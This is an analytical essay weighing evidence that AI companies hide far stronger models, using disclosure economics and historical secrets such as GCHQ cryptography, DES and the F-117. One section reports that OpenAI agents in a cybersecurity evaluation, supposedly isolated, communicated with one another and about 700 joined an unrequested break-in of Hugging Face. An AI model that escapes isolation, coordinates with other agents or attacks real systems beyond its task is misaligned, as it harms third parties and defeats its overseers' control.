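The number of sources, two dozen, makes a single disgruntled employee or a misunderstood rumour an unlikely explanation. Their account is also specific about where the models had improved. But "far more powerful" has no number attached, and it could describe almost any gap large enough for an employee to notice. A model six months ahead would have about 3.2 times the public time horizon, according to the formula for the capability gap, and many people would call that far more powerful. Some would say the same of a model three months ahead that had just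 solved a problem they cared about.

The people who spoke to Axios were also not a random sample. Alarmed employees have more reason to call a reporter than those who think everything is going well, which would tend to make the gap sound larger. And people who know about a debate over a model haven't necessarily used the model.

In the replies Mills reports, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied having much stronger models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The lack of a denial is only mild confirmation, because a company preparing to sell much stronger models would have little reason to deny having them.

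According to Mills' report, the internal models had not reached the level AI leaders have long forecast, where systems far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. The sources saw the fastest progress mostly in areas where a computer can check answers, which is where reinforcement learning works best. The report is therefore stronger evidence for a large gap in peak ability on checkable problems than for an equally large gap in everything else.

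The report's clearest contribution is a reason to expect longer release lags. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and perhaps give outsiders access through products for science, mathematics or business. If the companies did this, competition would no longer force them to release each new model. Some were also asking whether to train new models at all, and Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Training less or later slows progress in private models as well as public ones, so it wouldn't necessarily widen the gap.

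### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mills reports that Alpöge found the proof with an unreleased "research" version of Claude.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Outsiders therefore don't have to trust Anthropic's benchmarks, graders or description of the model. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof for more than 150 years, and this one is the best evidence so far that a company has had a model with extraordinary peak ability before the public could use it.

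The proof is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone. Alpöge guided the approach, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of how "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." So an expert and a model produced the result together, and few users have Alpöge's knowledge. A finished proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much computing power they used. A model that needs an expert and a huge budget to succeed once is still remarkable, but it is less capable than one that can settle any famous conjecture on request.

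The proof doesn't establish how far this Claude was ahead of the public one either. Mathematicians could already use strong public models, and none had published a proof of the hypothesis, which is some evidence for a gap. But few could have given a public model the same guidance and budget. Proving a theorem is also all or nothing, so a small improvement in a model can turn near misses into a proof. Measuring the gap would require giving a public Claude the same problem, help and computing power, preferably before anyone had published the answer.

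OpenAI's 722 October mathematics manuscripts also came from an unreleased model, though that model may have been closer to the public ones than it seemed. From the labels on OpenAI's loss chart, gw guesses that the model behind one of the company's mathematical breakthroughs was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining. If the guess is right, the public could soon use a system with the same base model. Any advantage OpenAI kept would come from later training, the scaffold, or the amount of computing power it could spend on each problem.

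### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mills lists this among the incidents caused by unreleased models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack.

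Like the Riemann proof, the break-in is evidence of a real achievement, in this case against a real company. It has an advantage over most evidence about hidden models because OpenAI did not choose it as a demonstration, whereas a company can choose to publicize its best mathematical result. The agents also needed more than technical skill, since they had to share information and divide up work that nobody had asked them to do.

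But hundreds of agents carried out the attack, so it is better evidence of what they could do together than of how capable any one of them was. It could have succeeded even if most of them contributed little. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's unreleased agents could break into a real company, but not whether 700 copies of the best public model could have done the same in July.

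## What silence and chosen demonstrations imply

OpenAI didn't plan for its agents to break into Hugging Face, but outsiders usually see only what a company chooses to show them. People can read both demonstrations and silence as support for the iceberg argument. An impressive demonstration might suggest that the company has something even better in reserve, and silence might suggest that it has something too good to show. Economists have studied this kind of situation since the early 1980s, and their best-known result implies something quite different about silence.

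### Why silence usually looks bad

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say nothing or be vague, but can't lie, because the buyer will open the box later and count. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with any apples could have said so and charged more. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, so the seller does best by telling them the exact number.

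Suppose many AI companies each have an unreleased model, the models' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and investors value each company at the expected quality of its model. If every company is silent, investors value each at 0.5, so every company with a model above 0.5 gains by publishing its results. The remaining silent companies then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too, and the average falls to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every company has published except perhaps the one with the worst model, which gains nothing by publishing.

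This is a serious objection to premise 3, the claim that what companies keep back is stronger than what they show. If companies behaved like Grossman's seller, only those with nothing worth showing would keep quiet.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by acting differently, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer.

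Milgrom then assumed that the buyer can take in only k pieces of data, a restriction that fits press releases fairly well. The salesman shows the k most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. If a company publishes its ten best results out of a hundred, outsiders should likewise expect the other ninety to be no better than the weakest of the ten.

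These results depend on strong assumptions: disclosure is free, the audience can check what is disclosed, and the audience knows that the sender has something to disclose. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A proof in Lean is like the diamond because a computer can check it, and publishing the proof reveals little about how the company trained the model. A company's statement that its internal models are far ahead is more like the doctor's claim, and Grossman's buyers would treat it as if the company had said nothing.

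That would have been too strict in September 2026. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 21, announced that a new internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but gave no details of most of them. Fifteen days later, OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 problems. Grossman's seller meets each buyer only once, but OpenAI had a reputation to lose and knew that mathematicians would soon ask for the proofs. An unproved claim is therefore some evidence if the company making it will have to back it up.

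### When a company with good results keeps quiet

Disclosure often has a cost, such as staff time or help to competitors. The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added such a cost to the theory in 1983. As Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, explains, managers in this model disclose only information above some threshold of quality. Suppose that publishing costs 0.2 on the same scale as before. A company exactly at the threshold t gains nothing either way, so its quality minus the cost must equal the average quality of the silent companies, which is t/2:

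t − 0.2 = t/2, so t = 0.4

Companies whose models have a quality below 0.4 stay silent, and the average quality of those models is 0.2. Silence no longer implies that a company has the worst possible model, but it still implies that the model isn't good.

A company may also have nothing to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not the earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, found that this doubt leads to only partial disclosure.

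Suppose that publishing is free again, but half the companies have no results yet because they haven't tested their models. A company with results publishes them if they are better than m, the average quality of all silent companies:

m = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × m²/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × m), so m ≈ 0.41

Companies with results below 0.41 can now hide among those that have no results. About 71% of the silent companies have no results yet. Some of these will turn out to have excellent models, but neither they nor outsiders know it yet. Of the silent companies, 14% have a model in the top fifth, compared with 20% of all companies, so silence still makes an excellent model less likely.

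Neither exception helps the iceberg argument much, because in both of them a company that knows it has an excellent model will say so. The argument needs companies to hide their best models in particular, for safety or to keep an advantage over competitors. Suppose that publishing costs 0.2 and that every company with a model above 0.8 keeps it secret, whatever investors would pay. The silent companies are then those below a threshold t and those above 0.8, so the threshold has to satisfy

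t − 0.2 = (t²/2 + 0.18) / (t + 0.2)

where 0.18 is the contribution of the top fifth (0.2 × 0.9). The solution is t = √0.44, or about 0.66. The threshold is higher than 0.4 because investors now think better of silence, so more mediocre companies can afford to keep quiet. The average quality of the silent companies rises to about 0.46, and 23% of them are in the top fifth.

Even if every company in the top fifth keeps its model secret, a company's silence raises the probability that it is in the top fifth only from 20% to about 23%, because 86% of companies are silent and most of them have mediocre models. The table shows how this result depends on the cost of publishing and on how many of the best companies stay silent.

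| Cost of publishing | Top-fifth companies that keep their models secret | Who stays silent | Average quality of the silent companies | Share of the silent companies in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Only the very worst | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | None | Below 0.40 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 0.2 | Half | Below 0.58, and half of those above 0.8 | 0.38 | 15% |
| 0.2 | All | Below 0.66, and all above 0.8 | 0.46 | 23% |
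| 0 | All | Below 0.43, and all above 0.8 | 0.43 | 32% |

If only half of the best companies keep their models secret, silence lowers the probability of an excellent model from 20% to 15%. At a publishing cost of 0.2, silence raises that probability only if more than about 79% of the best companies are secretive. Silence is most informative in the last row, where publishing is free and mediocre companies have less reason to keep quiet. But in every row, the average silent company is worse than the average company, so silence lowers the expected quality of a company's model even when it makes an excellent one more likely.

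The exact percentages depend on the invented numbers, but the condition behind them is general:

P(strong | silent) / P(strong) = P(silent | strong) / P(silent)

Silence supports the iceberg argument only if companies with a much stronger hidden model keep quiet more often than companies do on average. This is plausible where ordinary results are easy to publish and the reason for secrecy applies only to exceptional ones. A company that normally publishes its cyberattack scores and suddenly stops would fit these conditions fairly well, unlike one that never publishes much.

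AI companies' record so far is mixed evidence on whether they hide their best results. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview as too dangerous but still published its test scores, whereas OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret.

*Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) distinguishes two kinds of information, which may explain the difference. Information is proprietary if disclosing it could change the firm's future earnings. A training method is clearly proprietary, while a test score usually isn't. But a surprising score can become proprietary if it shows competitors that an approach works, as an early o1 score would have done. We should therefore expect companies to be most secretive about results that come from a new method. It is hard to say how often they succeed, because outsiders can't count the strong models that remain hidden.

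A company may also want investors to think its models are powerful and regulators to think they are harmless. It can prove that it has a strong model by showing what the model did, but it can hardly prove that it has no stronger one. Milgrom acknowledged that the full-disclosure result assumes buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Regulators can't verify such a statement from an AI company without inspecting the company, so its failure to prove that it has nothing stronger is very weak evidence of a stronger model.

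### One success out of how many attempts?

Published results need interpretation too, because a company can try many things and publish only what worked. If a model succeeds with probability s on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in fifty attempts. A model that succeeds 50% of the time has about the same chance in four. Someone shown only one success can't tell which model produced it, though one is ten times as reliable as the other.

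What a published success shows also depends on what the company selected it from. If the company ran the model on the same problem fifty times, the success makes the model look more reliable on that problem than it is. If it ran the model once on each of fifty problems, the model may be able to solve the published one every time, but the success still exaggerates how well it does on problems of that kind.

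OpenAI's early mathematics announcements left this open. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company found that proof while testing a model on a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August 2026, with computer-checkable proofs by an internal version of Astra. Willison (2026) noticed that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. A month later a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems in total, which would make the success rate 2%. The ten proofs are correct either way, but a model that solves ten hard problems out of 500 is very different from one that solves ten out of ten.

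### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October, OpenAI did publish the number of problems it had tried. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), on October 6 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made publishable progress on about 9% of them.

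*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 problems with progress as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results.

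Luck does not explain these results, even though the 6% success rate is close to the 5% in the example above. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so OpenAI was mainly selecting among problems, not repeated attempts. Mathematicians had also left these problems unsolved. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

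The results were also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI could have run all 4,000 problems for $400,000 to $4 million.

OpenAI published solutions to about 9% of the problems, which leaves about 3,600 for which it published nothing. Most of those attempts probably failed, ending with no proof or a wrong one. Some may have produced correct proofs that OpenAI hadn't finished checking, or progress too minor to write up. OpenAI may also have held back a few results, such as any that would help someone break encryption, but there is no evidence that it did. The company had strong reasons to publish solutions it could defend, so the unravelling argument works well here, and if a problem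 is missing from the release, the most likely reason is that the model didn't solve it.

The remainder does contain some hidden capability of a different kind, because three hours is a short time to spend on a famous open problem. OpenAI had earlier used the same model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. According to TechSpot, that project took millions of dollars' worth of computing, and OpenAI described it as the work of 10,000 agents over 88 hours. A similar effort would probably solve some of the 3,600, but OpenAI can't know which ones until it tries.

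OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the total. Someone who saw only the 372 successes could easily have imagined a model that solves nearly everything. Leech and colleagues note that the October rate is much lower than the 45% OpenAI had announced earlier. The two rates most likely refer to different sets of problems, so a success rate means little to anyone who doesn't know how the company chose the problems.

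Mathematicians had asked for this information a week before the release. AGMAI, an independent advisory group that OpenAI has consulted, drew on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community for its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group recommended that companies releasing many results at once explain how they chose the problems and report how many comparable ones their models had failed to solve. It also asked for the prompts behind every result, but OpenAI gave them for only ten. OpenAI did not follow the group's request to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use.

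Such requests can work even without legal force. A company could once leave out its failures without attracting much notice. Now that mathematicians ask for the number and expect to see it, leaving it out will look like an admission that it is embarrassing, just as silence does for Grossman's seller.

Letting outsiders choose the problems in advance is an even better protection. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at all ten problems of a challenge that leading mathematicians had set, so there were no unreported failures. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five attempts were probably correct, while experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about. Ten problems is a small sample, and five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

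Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a larger test, a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were all open in August 2026, with a fixed budget for each system. If a company committed, before knowing the result, to publishing its best internal model's score, comparing that score with the best public model's would measure the capability gap on problems of this kind.

### Why silence and disclosure can't both count as support

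When OpenAI announced in September that it had solved more than 100 open problems, someone could have argued that it must be hiding even more. Had OpenAI said nothing, the same person could have called its silence suspicious. Each argument may be reasonable by itself, but nobody can consistently accept both.

Let H be the hypothesis that a company has a large hidden lead, and suppose that over the next month the company will either disclose something (D) or stay silent (S). Then

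P(H) = P(D) × P(H | D) + P(S) × P(H | S)

The probability of a large hidden lead (H) before the month begins is a weighted average of its probabilities after disclosure and after silence. An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so if silence raises the probability of H, disclosure must lower it, and vice versa. Milgrom's proof of full disclosure relies on the same fact, that a buyer's expectations after hearing the salesman must average out to what they were before.

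In the example where every top-fifth company keeps its model secret, the probability that a company has an excellent model starts at 20%. It rises to 23% if the company stays silent, which happens 86% of the time, and falls to zero if the company publishes, which happens 14% of the time, because no company that publishes is in the top fifth. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each case happens, is still 20%.

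Whether silence or disclosure should count as support depends on what one believes about companies, not on the formula. Someone who thinks companies hide their best models should become less worried when one publishes its results, while someone who thinks companies show off their best work should take silence as a sign of weakness. It is important to choose between these views before the news arrives.

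However, a demonstration can raise outsiders' estimate of a company's capabilities while lowering their estimate of how much it is hiding. OpenAI's October release showed that its unreleased model was remarkably good at mathematics. It also revealed much of that ability, because outsiders now knew roughly what share of hard problems the model could solve and at what cost.

A spectacular disclosure may reasonably raise the probability of a hidden lead, and a modest one may lower it. But the updated probability must equal the starting probability on average across all possible outcomes, including silence. Anyone who expects to become more confident in a large hidden lead whatever the company does should already be more confident.

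## Secret work that was ahead of public knowledge

Outsiders can't yet check most guesses about what AI companies are hiding, but several older secrets have come out, so we can compare what outsiders believed at the time with what was true. People remember these cases because the secret work was ahead of public knowledge, so they are poor evidence of how often secret work is ahead. They are better evidence of how long such leads last and whether outsiders could have estimated their size.

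### The missing fission papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that by early 1942 foreign physics journals had stopped publishing new results on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a bomb possible. Shamberg (2001) writes in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that American, British and German journals had published nothing new on the subject after autumn 1941, and that Flyorov concluded all three countries were developing nuclear weapons. When colleagues and officials ignored his warnings, he wrote to Stalin.

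American physicists had deliberately stopped publishing their research on fission. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, describes an attempt in spring 1939 to stop publication by voluntary agreement. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but France's Frédéric Joliot refused, so publication continued for about another year. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published, mainly because of fission.

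Flyorov was right about the United States and Britain, but only half right about Germany. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that Germany had perhaps 1,000 people on its project but essentially decided against building a bomb. The same reasoning would have failed for the Soviet Union, where fission research stopped in June 1941 because the physicists moved to other war work. An American who noticed the lack of Soviet papers that winter might have inferred a bomb project that didn't exist.

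Suppose fission papers would stop in 95% of cases if a country had a bomb project, and in 30% of cases if it had none. Someone who started at even odds would put the chance of a project at 76% after seeing the papers stop. The evidence was stronger for the United States, because its physicists began withholding papers in 1940, when the country wasn't yet at war and other war work was less likely to explain the gap.

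Flyorov and a colleague had also discovered a new kind of fission in 1940, and no American had responded. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the weapons physicist Herbert York, who thought this silence had helped convince the Soviets. The blog also suggests a reason for the silence that had less to do with secrecy: the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Hitler.

The missing papers supported Flyorov's inference that a project existed, but they didn't show how far anyone had got. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942, according to a review of Holloway's book by the physicist Rudolf Peierls in The New York Review of Books. At that point the Americans didn't have a working reactor, let alone a bomb.

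The gap in the journals also wasn't what persuaded Stalin, who may never have seen Flerov's letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. A spy had already sent Moscow a British report in October 1941 that explained how to build a bomb. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and Stalin approved a small project only in September 1942. But the gap did help Soviet intelligence. Leonid Kvasnikov, an intelligence officer, noticed it too and asked agents in four countries to find out where the research was happening.

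The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States in both building its first reactor and testing its first atomic bomb, which it did in August 1949. The American bomb project had been secret for years, but the public learned of the bomb just three weeks after its first test, when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. Armed forces had to distribute enormous quantities of keys, and cryptographers thought it obvious that there was no alternative. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis describes how he and two colleagues at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, found a way to communicate secretly without first sharing a key.

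James Ellis got the idea from a 1944 Bell Telephone report. It described a phone line on which the recipient adds noise to drown out the speaker, then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only noise, even though the speaker and the recipient share no secret. This works because the recipient takes part in the encryption.

In January 1970 Ellis proved that the same thing was possible for written messages. His proof uses three huge look-up tables that anyone may own:

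1. The recipient picks a secret number k, looks it up in the first table to get x, and sends x.
2. The sender looks up x and the message p in the second table to get z, and sends z.
3. The recipient looks up k and z in the third table, which gives back p.

An eavesdropper sees x and z but can't recover p without k. If the tables are large and random enough, nobody can work backwards from x to k. Such tables were far too big to build, and Ellis left the search for a practical version to better number theorists.

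Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends only their product, N. The sender turns the message M into

C = M^N mod N

which is the remainder after dividing M^N by N. With the toy values P = 3 and Q = 5, N is 15 and the message 7 becomes 13. The recipient, who knows P and Q, calculates that 13³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and that 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The only number below 15 with both remainders is 7. An eavesdropper would have to find P and Q from N, which is very hard when the primes are large. This is a special case of RSA, the method that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described in April 1977.

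Malcolm Williamson then found a way for two people to agree on a key in public. Both know a number x and a modulus q. One picks a secret number a and sends x^a mod q, and the other picks a secret number b and sends x^b mod q. Both can then calculate the key, x^(ab) mod q. Williamson wrote this up in August 1976, long after thinking of it, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method that November.

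GCHQ was therefore about six years and five months ahead on the basic idea of public-key cryptography, which Diffie and Hellman first presented in June 1976. It was about three years and four months ahead on RSA, and somewhere between three months and three years ahead on key agreement. Outsiders had no reason to suspect this. Nobody had published on the subject before, so there was no drop in publications to notice, and GCHQ had no product they could examine.

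GCHQ released Ellis's account in December 1997. In *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, Blaze (1997) called it "the most interesting paper I've seen in a while". *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. The secret had lasted almost 28 years, but GCHQ had no lead for the last 20 because everyone else had the same methods.

GCHQ's lead was also narrow. Ellis acknowledges that GCHQ did not anticipate another family of public-key methods, based on the knapsack problem, though these turned out to be weak. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) argues that GCHQ had the mathematics without understanding its significance. It missed digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and the first military device to use public-key cryptography came only in the 1980s. Schneier goes too far when he says the British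 didn't see a solution to the problem of managing keys, since Ellis says the work began with that problem. But outsiders developed the idea further within a few years than GCHQ had, despite its head start.

### The attack that IBM knew about

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the traffic between its cash machines and its central computer. The resulting cipher became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. IBM let the government publish the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) later explained them. Coppersmith had been on the design team, which by 1974 knew of a powerful attack that nobody had published.

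DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round combines parts of the message and the key with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, and puts the result through eight look-up tables called S-boxes. The attack, differential cryptanalysis, compares two messages whose difference the attacker has chosen. If a and b are matching parts of the two messages and k is part of the key, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

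The unknown key cancels out, so the attacker knows exactly how the inputs to an S-box differ. The attacker can't be sure how the outputs differ, but some differences are much more likely than others. An attacker who guesses correctly through enough rounds can work out the key.

IBM's team designed the S-boxes so that each bet succeeds at most a quarter of the time, and connected the rounds so that an attacker must make at least 1.6 bets per round on average. The best attack has to get through 12 rounds, which takes about 19 bets. If the bets are independent, the chance of winning them all is at most (1/4)^19, or one in 275 billion. The attack is useless against DES in practice because the target's own machine would have to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

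The team kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA). Publishing the design criteria would have revealed the attack, which works against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

Outsiders could inspect every entry in the S-boxes but had no explanation for them. Many suspected a trap door, a deliberate weakness that would let the NSA read messages, as people later did with the unexplained numbers behind the NSA's elliptic curves. IBM was indeed hiding something about the S-boxes, but it was a strength. The NSA did push to weaken the cipher by shortening its key, whose length was public. According to an encyclopedia article in SolarSPELL, a digital library, the NSA tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56.

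Academics rediscovered the attack between 1988 and 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir described how to break versions of DES with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key; full DES has 16. DES resisted the attack much better than a cipher with random S-boxes would have, which strongly suggested that its designers had known about it. So evidence of the hidden knowledge had been public since the 1970s, but outsiders couldn't recognise most of it until they had discovered the attack themselves.

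The lead of roughly 16 years covered one technique. In *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis*, Schneier describes a second powerful attack on DES from the same period, which exploits places where the cipher is almost linear. One of the criteria Coppersmith lists limits near-linearity, but only for single output bits of an S-box, and the second attack could also use combinations of output bits.

### A secret aircraft with thousands of staff

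The US Air Force decided in December 1978 to build an attack plane that radar could barely detect. The plane, the F-117, first flew in June 1981 and was ready for operations in October 1983. The Pentagon didn't acknowledge it until November 1988, seven years and five months after its first flight.

The F-117 program was large. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) reports that the 59 aircraft cost $6.56 billion and that the F-117 wing had 2,500 military personnel and 1,000 civilians. The Air Force kept the program secret by running it under strict rules from a remote base in the Nevada desert. Transport planes delivered each aircraft there at night. Pilots and mechanics flew in every week on a chartered airliner, often started work an hour after sunset, and couldn't tell their families where they had been. The Air Force did not acknowledge the aircraft even after losing two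 in crashes in 1986 and 1987.

When the Pentagon released a photograph of the F-117, it chose an oblique angle that showed the flat, radar-scattering panels but concealed much of the plane's shape. According to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*, the magazine got its own grainy picture five months later, which revealed the silhouette and the angle of the wings. Outsiders also misjudged the plane's quality. Some called it the "Wobbly Goblin" because they thought it handled badly, which its pilots denied.

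The F-117 was years ahead in evading radar but ordinary in most other ways. To reduce risk and save time, Lockheed built it with proven parts, including flight controls adapted from the F-16, engines adapted from the Navy's F/A-18, the navigation system of the B-52 and the brakes of a business jet. Someone who learned about the F-117 in 1985 would have been badly wrong to conclude that American military aviation as a whole was a decade ahead of public knowledge.

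Secrecy also made the aircraft harder to use. After the announcement, pilots could train in daylight, which made first flights in a single-seat plane much easier.

### AlphaGo's private match

In October 2015 Google DeepMind invited Fan Hui, the European champion of the board game Go, to its London office to play its program AlphaGo. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* describes a private match with few spectators. AlphaGo won 5–0. No program had beaten a professional before, and outsiders still believed that programs could not yet beat strong human players.

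Google announced the result about three and a half months later, in late January 2016, on the day the journal Nature published a paper about AlphaGo. Most of the delay was probably due to preparing the paper and getting it through review. Google had also arranged AlphaGo's next match, against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, for March, so it did not intend to keep the program secret for long.

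The lag was short, but the gap was enormous. According to Google's *AlphaGo*, the program had won all but one of 500 games against the other top programs. On the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use to compare strength, odds of 499 to 1 correspond to a lead of

400 · log₁₀(499) ≈ 1,080 points

AlphaGo's new combination of methods produced a sudden jump in playing strength, which the earlier formula for the capability gap would not have predicted. Nobody could have estimated AlphaGo's strength from the Go programs on sale in 2015.

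A year later, in January 2017, DeepMind had AlphaGo play anonymously online as "Master", and it won all 60 of its games against top professionals, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo*. The public could see how strong Master was but not who had built it. In both years DeepMind's lead was confined to Go, and AlphaGo's results showed little about how good DeepMind's systems were at anything else.

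### How long the leads lasted

These secrets ended in two ways. Outsiders learned that somebody had the capability, or they developed it themselves.

| Secret capability | Time until outsiders knew who had it | Time until outsiders had it too |
|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb, from its first test | 3 weeks | 4 years |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Almost 28 years | About 6½ years |
| GCHQ's version of RSA | 24 years | Almost 3½ years |
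| Differential cryptanalysis | About 20 years | About 16 years |
| F-117, from its first flight | Almost 7½ years | No rival had one when it was announced |
| AlphaGo, from the Fan Hui match | 3½ months | No rival had one when it was announced |

The first three premises of the iceberg argument held in every case: the capability existed in private first, its owners didn't disclose it at once, and it was stronger than any public capability of its kind. The fourth premise, that outsiders can infer the size of the hidden part from the visible part, failed each time. Even Flyorov, who made the best inference, could not have said whether the Americans were one year or ten years from a bomb.

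The table can include only secrets that became public. Ellis explains that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only when they clearly have nothing more to gain from keeping it, so the table may be missing the secrets kept longest. In 1998, for example, Schneier wrote that nobody outside the NSA knew whether it had developed public-key cryptography before hearing of it from the British or the press.

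### What made long secrets possible

State backing did the most to keep such work secret. A government can fund work for years without showing investors or customers anything, and it can prosecute people who leak. The leading AI companies depend on investors and paying customers, and employees who leak mostly face penalties under their contracts. AI work could become easier to hide if a government took over a project or classified it.

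Having no customers helped GCHQ and the Air Force keep their work secret, but IBM kept its secret despite having customers. Banks could use DES for years without learning why its S-boxes looked as they did. AI companies can likewise sell a model without explaining how they trained it. The secret is safest if the product gives no sign of it. DES just looked like a cipher with odd tables, whereas competitors could tell from the release of o1 that a new kind of training worked.

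Few competitors were working on the same problems. In 1970 hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies did serious research on cryptography, and academics caught up with GCHQ within a few years of starting. This condition clearly doesn't hold for AI companies, several of which work on the same problems with similar methods and hire from one another. Their leads are usually short.

Small staffs matter because every additional person might talk. If each of n people has a probability p of leaking the secret in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that it survives T years is

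(1 − p)^(nT)

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in any given year. Coppersmith names ten developers of DES, and a secret shared by ten people would have an 85% chance of lasting 16 years. A secret shared by the F-117's 3,500 staff would have about a one in 40 million chance of lasting five years. To give it an even chance, the yearly risk per person would have to be about one in 25,000. The Air Force must have come close to that through screening, isolation and the threat of punishment.

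If 1,000 employees of an AI company knew about a model and leaks occurred at an average rate of one per thousand people per year, the secret would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. The real leak rate seems to be higher, since more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios for a single article about unreleased models. A training method that only ten people understand would be less likely to leak, and companies can restrict knowledge of a method much more easily than knowledge of a model that half the staff use every day.

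The last condition is that the work leaves few traces. Ellis thought of his proof in bed and needed only paper to write it down. The F-117 programme needed a desert runway and 54 hangars. Training a large model is more like the F-117 programme, because it takes data centres that outsiders can see. But a discovery made with a trained model may leave as few traces as Ellis's proof did.

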